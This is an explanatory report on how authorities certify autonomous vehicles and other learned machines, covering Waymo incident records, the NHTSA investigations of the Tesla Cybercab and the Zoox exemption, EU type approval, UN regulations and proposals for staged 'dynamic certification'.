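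According to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Testing the driving software alone would not have exposed this fault, since the decision came from a person. US senator Markey (2026) has told NHTSA that standards for remote assistants vary widely between companies.

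NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Neither the district's count nor Waymo's includes how many stopped buses the cars encountered, so it is unclear whether they pass stopped buses more or less often than human drivers do.

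### Closed freeways and flooded roads

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

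NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April, nine days after the first and one day after the other five. It met about the San Francisco events the day after they happened. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

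Testers could easily have staged a closed ramp, and the Phoenix closures were planned in advance. A row of cones next to another hazard is harder to anticipate, because the tester has to think of the combination. The May events also show that a fix for one set of failures may reveal little about similar ones.

Developers can sometimes respond to an incident faster by narrowing the system's operational design domain than by fixing the fault. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down, but still drove into the water. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

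### The power cut and the emergency crews

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled at them. According to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, the cars blocked streets and delayed one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually.

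Testing how one car handles a dark traffic light would not show what happens when a whole fleet meets dark lights at once and many cars need help from the same remote staff. Failure rates measured with one machine per scenario would miss this problem. Developers could test for it by simulating the whole fleet and running a drill for the staff.

Emergency crews had complained of similar trouble for months. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* describes a recording of a private meeting in which crews told federal officials about frozen and stuck cars. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a count of at least six emergencies up to March 2026 in which responders had to take control of a Waymo, including one in which the officer was on the way to a mass shooting.

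NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July. Excerpts from his letter in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describe cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that Morrison rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". He seems right, since any large city has emergencies every day. Developers can work with a local fire brigade to stage scenes with flares, cones and parked fire engines, but they can't stage every arrangement a real emergency might produce.

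### Why the average hides these failures

Waymo has a good crash rate, but its vehicles have also failed repeatedly in ways that crash statistics leave out. When they passed school buses, they hit no children, so those failures weren't counted. A vehicle that blocks an ambulance may also cause a patient's death without being in a crash.

Even if the failures had injured ten children, Waymo's injury rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, still 81% below the benchmark. When new videos of Waymo cars passing buses appeared, a company spokesperson told The Independent that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers. That may be true, but a crash rate doesn't measure how likely a car is to wait for a bus.

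These failures also cluster, because every car runs the same policy. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same odd mistake in the same area on one day. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), a school police official said that ticketed human drivers tend not to reoffend, but complained that "the Waymos were not learning". Because the policy is shared, a developer that has understood the fault can also send a good fix to thousands of cars within days.

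A certifier therefore needs separate counts of encounters and failures for the situations that matter most, such as stopped buses and emergency scenes. A crash near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows another limit of averages. Santa Monica Daily Press reports that a child ran out between two stopped cars and was hit by a Waymo, which had been travelling at 17 mph and braked. She had minor injuries. The injury count includes the crash but doesn't show whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school, which investigators want to know.

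### Other machines

Records for other embodied systems are much sparser and mostly lack a measure of use comparable to mileage. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving surgical robots, but not the total number of operations, which is needed to calculate rates. Surgeons also control most of these robots directly, so the reports provide little evidence about the safety of learned policies.

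American drone operators must report accidents that cause serious injury or significant damage, but an accident count doesn't show how many flights had no accident or whether a learned policy was controlling the drone. Pavement delivery robots have no national reporting system comparable to the one for driverless cars, so the evidence is mostly local reports and company statements. Humanoids and picking arms come under general workplace injury rules, which were not written to record what software a machine was running.

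The lack of records for picking arms is a missed opportunity. A thousand arms that each handle 600 items an hour for 16 hours a day would make 300 million picks in about a month. If no hand were crushed during those picks, the record would support a limit of one crushed hand per 100 million picks. The operators would have to pool their counts of picks and injuries and record which version of the policy each arm was running.

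### The public as a test population

Unlike passengers in a driverless car, pedestrians and children getting off a bus have not chosen to be exposed to it. Amy Witherite, a trial lawyer quoted by Axios, asks whether Waymo's cars have earned the right to "keep testing" on streets full of families. A police official in WIRED's recording said that companies had deployed the technology too quickly, "when it wasn't really ready".

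The usual reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the crash record of human drivers. Waymo estimates that its fleet, which drives over four million miles a week, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

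That estimate uses the company's crash rates and assumes that each Waymo mile replaces a mile of human driving. But robotaxis drive empty between passengers, and Teoh and colleagues note that this extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. If 40% of the miles were empty and the rest replaced trips in private cars, the fleet would still prevent one such crash about every 15 days.

The argument that delaying release causes harm is weaker when a system is first released, because there is no service record yet to support it. Uber and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could have made the same argument before their accidents. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes later shut down.

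A good average also doesn't justify continuing to operate in the one situation where the cars keep failing. Waymo withdrew from freeways and flood-prone roads while it worked on fixes, but it refused to stop operating in Austin at school travel times. Human drivers there have 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Accepting that rate on the miles handed back to them seems reasonable to keep the cars away from school buses until a fix was shown to work, even though some of the human drivers would have passed the buses too.

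## How licensing authorities weigh the evidence

The school district in Austin could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school travel times, and Waymo refused. The legal process for allowing a machine into use determines whether an authority can impose such a limit and what evidence it sees beforehand. American car makers certify their own vehicles. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Some authorities also grant limited permission and widen it as the machine builds up a record.

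| Route | Evidence before release | Who runs the tests | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification (US cars) | Whatever the maker needs to show that it meets the standards | The maker, though the authority can check later | No new approval, but the maker must recall unsafe vehicles |
| Type approval (EU cars) | Documents, an audit, and track and road tests | The maker, and a test organisation working for the authority | The authority must approve changes that affect what it approved |
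| Staged permission (Zoox) | An argument that the vehicle is as safe as a compliant one | The maker, which then reports on its service | The authority can change the operating conditions |

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, NHTSA sets performance requirements and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. A manufacturer can choose its own evidence, but it may not issue a certificate if, taking reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said it based its first certificate on "a series of physical tests, computer simulations, engineering analyses, and technical milestones", according to an NHTSA order.

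The certificate covers federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. None of these standards tests how well an automated system drives, so a car could meet them all and still drive past stopped school buses. An update that changes only the car's driving therefore doesn't affect the certificate. NHTSA can use its recall powers to respond to a dangerous update, but only after the update is on the road.

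On 3 September 2026, Tesla put more than 40 Cybercabs into paid service in Austin. The car has two seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Tesla certified that the car meets all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the process and data behind the certificate, including how far it relied on Tesla's decision that some standards don't apply to the car.

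The dispute is mostly about the word "applicable". The federal brake standard requires a foot control, and the Cybercab has none. A manufacturer could argue that this requirement can't apply to a car without a driver. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted in Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, sees no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab complies. Stan (2026) points out in *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it* that self-certification is the normal procedure, and that the open question is whether it covers a car without controls that the standards specify.

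A week after the launch, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. It asked whether Tesla had used physical tests, simulation or engineering analysis for each standard, and whether it had fitted temporary controls for certification and then removed them. Refusing to answer can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026).

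Tesla answered by the 30 October deadline but asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that the only substantial public document is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, which doesn't explain how the car complies. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, also found no information in the public version of the answers. NHTSA had not found the car non-compliant by then. It may still require Tesla to release more, but outsiders could not judge the evidence two months after the first paid rides.

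Texas has required its own authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles since May 2026. Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026) lists the conditions: the operator must declare that its vehicles comply with federal rules, carry insurance and a data recorder, and ensure that they can bring themselves to a safe state. The state can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. But the declaration about federal rules depends on the same certificate that NHTSA is now investigating, so state and federal regulators can both rely on the same unchecked claim by the manufacturer.

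### The Zoox exemption

Zoox also began by certifying its own vehicles. NHTSA investigated and took the position that even driverless vehicles need certain hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors. Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the rules, but it applied for an exemption.

In August 2025, NHTSA allowed Zoox to demonstrate a list of named vehicles on public roads without charging for rides. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met all the standards, and NHTSA closed its investigation. This is the closest precedent for the Cybercab. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, which may settle part of the Tesla dispute. According to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026), the existing standards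 stay in force until the rulemaking is complete.

The commercial exemption followed in July 2026, when NHTSA (2026) released Zoox from parts of eight standards until July 2028 on the grounds that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public. The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* reports that Zoox must also publish maps of where the vehicles operate, keep its remote operators in the United States, and report crashes and inappropriate stops.

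NHTSA controls the service through Operational Authorizations, which it can update and expand as the technology matures. It can also withdraw the exemption. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's equipment exceeds the performance the standards require, but the agency still wants to make sure the automated driving works properly. The finding of equal safety therefore seems to rest mainly on equipment, with much of the evidence about driving still to come from the service itself.

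The size of the fleet determines how soon that evidence arrives. Waymo's fleet of about 3,900 cars drives some four million miles a week, or roughly 1,000 miles per car. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it received its exemption. At Waymo's mileage per car, they would take about nine months to drive 3.9 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet must drive without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing the same for deaths requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take the 105 vehicles half a century. A fleet of 2,500 could drive that far in about two years, which is also how long the exemption lasts.

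The miles driven can all support a single safety claim only if the software stays much the same. NHTSA will also need counts of both encounters and incidents, as in the case of Waymo vehicles and school buses.

### The planned American standards

NHTSA wants to fill the gap in its standards with tests of "behavioral competencies", the things a driverless car must be able to do. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency plans to consult the public and the industry first and to finish before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants objective standards so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes.

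Under self-certification, a maker can certify that its car stops within a stated distance, because anyone who repeats the test should get the same result, but it can't sensibly certify that an expert would find its safety argument convincing.

The law firm Hunton (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that NHTSA is funding to gather data for the standards. Three years from July 2026 is about six months after the presidential term ends, so the timetable looks tight. Hunton also presents the consortium as the industry's opportunity to define the standards for NHTSA. NHTSA needs developers' data because they know the most about how their cars fail, but it should be wary of letting them choose the test cases.

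### Type approval in Europe and the UN regulation

To sell the Cybercab in the European Union, Tesla would need approval under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, even with an American certificate. The maker applies to the authority of one member state, which relies on a designated test organisation called a technical service. An ordinary approval is then valid throughout the Union.

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer documents its design and safety analysis, and the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management. The technical service witnesses or runs tests on a track and, where appropriate, on public roads. The manufacturer can use simulation if it shows that its tools are credible, and must report on safety after release. As adopted in 2022, the regulation applied only to small series, which for passenger cars meant up to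 1,500 vehicles of one type a year.

The regulation also suggests a risk threshold of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though a maker may justify another measure. At 25 miles per hour, the US death rate for human driving of 1.09 per 100 million miles equals about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the European threshold is nearly three times as strict. Showing that a car meets the threshold from failure-free driving alone would take 30 million hours, or more than nine years for a fleet of 1,500 cars driving as much as Waymo's. An authority that approves a car before sale therefore can't have seen it meet the threshold in practice, and has to rely on the maker's analysis and the audit.

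UN Regulation No. 156 requires a vehicle maker to have an approved system for managing software updates. The maker assesses each update and, if it affects something the authority approved, must get the approval extended before release. This works well for a small change such as a new radio menu, but retraining a driving policy might change almost any behaviour. Because the maker is the first to assess whether the approval still holds, much depends on its judgement even under type approval.

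WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, writes many of the technical requirements that Europe uses. Its Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, a much narrower task than driverless travel in a city. The forum has also developed general rules for automated driving systems, scheduled for adoption in June 2026. They come in two versions, a UN regulation for countries that use type approval and a global technical regulation that can also serve countries with self-certification.

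The UN approach combines track tests, road tests and in-service monitoring with an audit of the manufacturer. The audit can check how the manufacturer looks for hazards, but a car can still be unsafe even if that process is good. The combination is sensible, though the authority still has to decide how much a good result in one part can make up for doubt in another.

China is preparing a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. A Level 3 car drives itself under some conditions, but a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the standard was going through the approval process. It would give China binding requirements while American regulators are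 still gathering data for theirs.

### Robots and aircraft

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

The assessment the picking arm needs depends on which component performs the safety function. If a learned policy moves the arm and a simple circuit limits its force, only the circuit performs the safety function, and the maker may be able to assess the arm without an outside body. If a neural network detects hands and stops the gripper, the maker would probably need an outside body. This gives makers a good reason to keep learned components out of safety functions. It may also leave a gap, because the policy could still throw a heavy item at someone without any safety function failing.

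People could dispute whether the phrase "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before sale. The EU's AI Act adds further requirements, and Perlo and colleagues call its overlap with the Machinery Regulation confusing. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be able to log which versions of safety software have been installed and to keep the log for five years. Anyone who makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan, and that creates a new hazard and requires new protective measures, takes on the manufacturer's duties.

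Standards for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, set limits that a technician can check with a force gauge. The ISO specification on collaborative robots, which ISO incorporated into its main industrial robot standard in 2025, limits the force of clamping a hand to 140 newtons. The arm's 50-newton limit is well below that. Pressure has separate limits because a sharp edge can injure someone at a low force.

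Robots that balance need different rules, since an emergency stop that cuts the power makes them fall. ISO has been developing a separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1. Until such standards are complete, the maker of a humanoid can cite fewer agreed tests and must justify more of its design itself.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is extending development assurance to machine learning. Under its 2024 guidance, developers should show that their training data represent the intended operating conditions, keep test data separate, and check that the trained model still behaves correctly on the aircraft's computer. The guidance covers only systems that assist or work with people, and only models that stop learning before use. These limits are sensible, but they exclude the machines that are hardest to certify, such as a self-flying aircraft that keeps learning in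 use. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal requirements based on this work.

### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose making staged permission the normal procedure. Their certificate is a list of permitted pairs of use and context, such as delivering packages in a suburb, which the authority revises as evidence comes in. They divide the evidence into three stages:

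1. **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or another controlled setting. The developers check that the software does what they intended and build a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings.
2. **Transitional testing** moves to realistic settings under close control. Testers deliberately look for difficult conditions to find out where the machine fails.
3. **Confirmatory testing** is real use within the permitted pairs, with monitoring that becomes lighter as the record grows.

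A machine can move back to an earlier stage at any time, and developers can change the design as well as the permitted contexts. Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that has to land wherever it loses its radio connection and could land on a delivery robot. In their model, the drone loses its connection with probability $p_1$ at each step and regains it with probability $p_2$.

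If the designers assume that the two probabilities are equal, the drone completes its mission safely at least about 93% of the time. If tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers recalculate with the model. They might permit flights only where $p_1$ is at most 0.15, improve the radio, or let the drone land on roofs. If it can land on roofs, the drone can succeed whatever the two probabilities are, although it may have to wait a long time for the robot to move.

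The example shows how a change in context can substitute for many tests. It has little bearing on certifying a real drone, because the model is a small grid in which the robot moves at random, and a 7% failure rate would be unacceptable if failure meant hitting a person.

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their proposal with the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Developers try a drug on a small group, then on larger ones, and keep watching for side effects after approval. They say these procedures can't simply be copied for software but do prove that a staged system can work.

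The comparison with drugs is strongest on limiting exposure. This may even be easier with driverless cars, because an operator can confine a fleet to certain streets, while doctors can often prescribe a drug for uses other than the approved ones. Waymo withdrew its whole fleet from freeways when the cars kept entering construction zones.

The drug-trial model works less well for updates. A drug remains the same molecule from the first trial to the pharmacy, but a driving policy may change every few weeks. If each version had to repeat every stage, no version would reach the last one. The FDA's procedure for medical devices that contain AI is a closer model, because it lets manufacturers get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how they will be tested. For a car, such a plan could list the tests that every new version must pass and the changes that require a return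 to a smaller fleet.

Drug trials have a control group and participants who agree to take part, while pedestrians near a road test have not given their consent. Like road tests, drug trials can miss rare harms. A final-stage trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Regulators can accept this when the drug's benefit to sick people is large, but a robotaxi benefits someone crossing the street less directly.

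The proposal leaves open how quickly an authority should widen a permission. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests a rough answer. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a death and the authority has no other evidence. If it permits another 10 million miles, the chance of at least one death is 50%, and the expected number of deaths is one. If it permits only 1 million more, the chance is 9% and the expected number is 0.1.

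A fleet that starts with one million incident-free miles and doubles its total at each stage passes 275 million miles in nine stages, while a fleet that increases its total by a tenth at each stage needs 59 stages. An authority can justify the faster schedule only with other evidence that the cars are safe, such as simulation results or a proof about a safety monitor.

### Pass-or-fail tests or audited arguments

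Morrison argues that with objective tests, makers know what is required of them, the public can understand the result, and the authority can repeat the test. Supporters of audited arguments reply that no list of tests can cover every situation on an open road, and that a developer can tune its policy to a published list. The Michigan assessment gave both sides some support. It found specific, serious faults, but one driving system passed different sets of skills in two versions of the test.

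Objective rules can also block a safe design. The requirement for a foot-operated brake is easy to check, but a driverless car without a pedal fails it however well the car stops. NHTSA now wants to keep the braking performance requirement and drop the pedal requirement. A maker can adapt a safety argument to an unusual machine without waiting for a new rule. This helps makers of delivery robots and humanoids, for which few tests exist. However, two assessors may judge the same argument differently, and a maker can't be sure of the result until the assessment ends.

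Both approaches require more work per machine from small makers. For example, a standard that covers 14 manoeuvres, with 40 cases for each and three runs per case, would require 1,680 runs. In the California track experiment, eight people completed about 25 runs in a day. At that pace, the tests would take 67 days and about 540 person-days. That is about a tenth of a person-day per car for a fleet of 5,000, and about 11 person-days per car for a fleet of 50. A maker that updates its software every month could not finish testing one version before releasing the next.

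An audited safety argument requires fewer days of track testing than a fixed list of tests, but more specialists. A small company may have to hire safety engineers to write the argument and then pay an outside assessor. However, less dangerous systems can require less work, since a slow pavement robot needs a shorter argument than a robotaxi, whereas a fixed list of tests costs the same for every company that has to pass it.

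The difference in work between checking test results and reviewing safety arguments is larger for authorities. Once a test exists, an authority can check a result quickly, but it needs engineers who can find the weak points in each argument. Zoox answered NHTSA's questions in January 2026. NHTSA asked for public comments in March and decided at the end of July, more than six months after Zoox's answers. The decision covered one vehicle and eight equipment standards. General Motors' Cruise applied for an exemption for its own shuttle and never received one, according to InsideEVs. An authority with too few engineers may therefore delay good machines or approve arguments it hasn't properly examined.

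Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification, with industry-led standards until legislation is in place. For self-driving cars, it seems best to require pass-or-fail tests for common hazards that testers can stage. For example, a car should wait behind a stopped school bus until the lights go off, and one that doesn't should fail, whatever its maker argues. Tests of single cars can't show what a whole fleet will do in a power cut, so the maker should have to argue that the fleet would be safe, and the authority should have the staff to challenge that argument.
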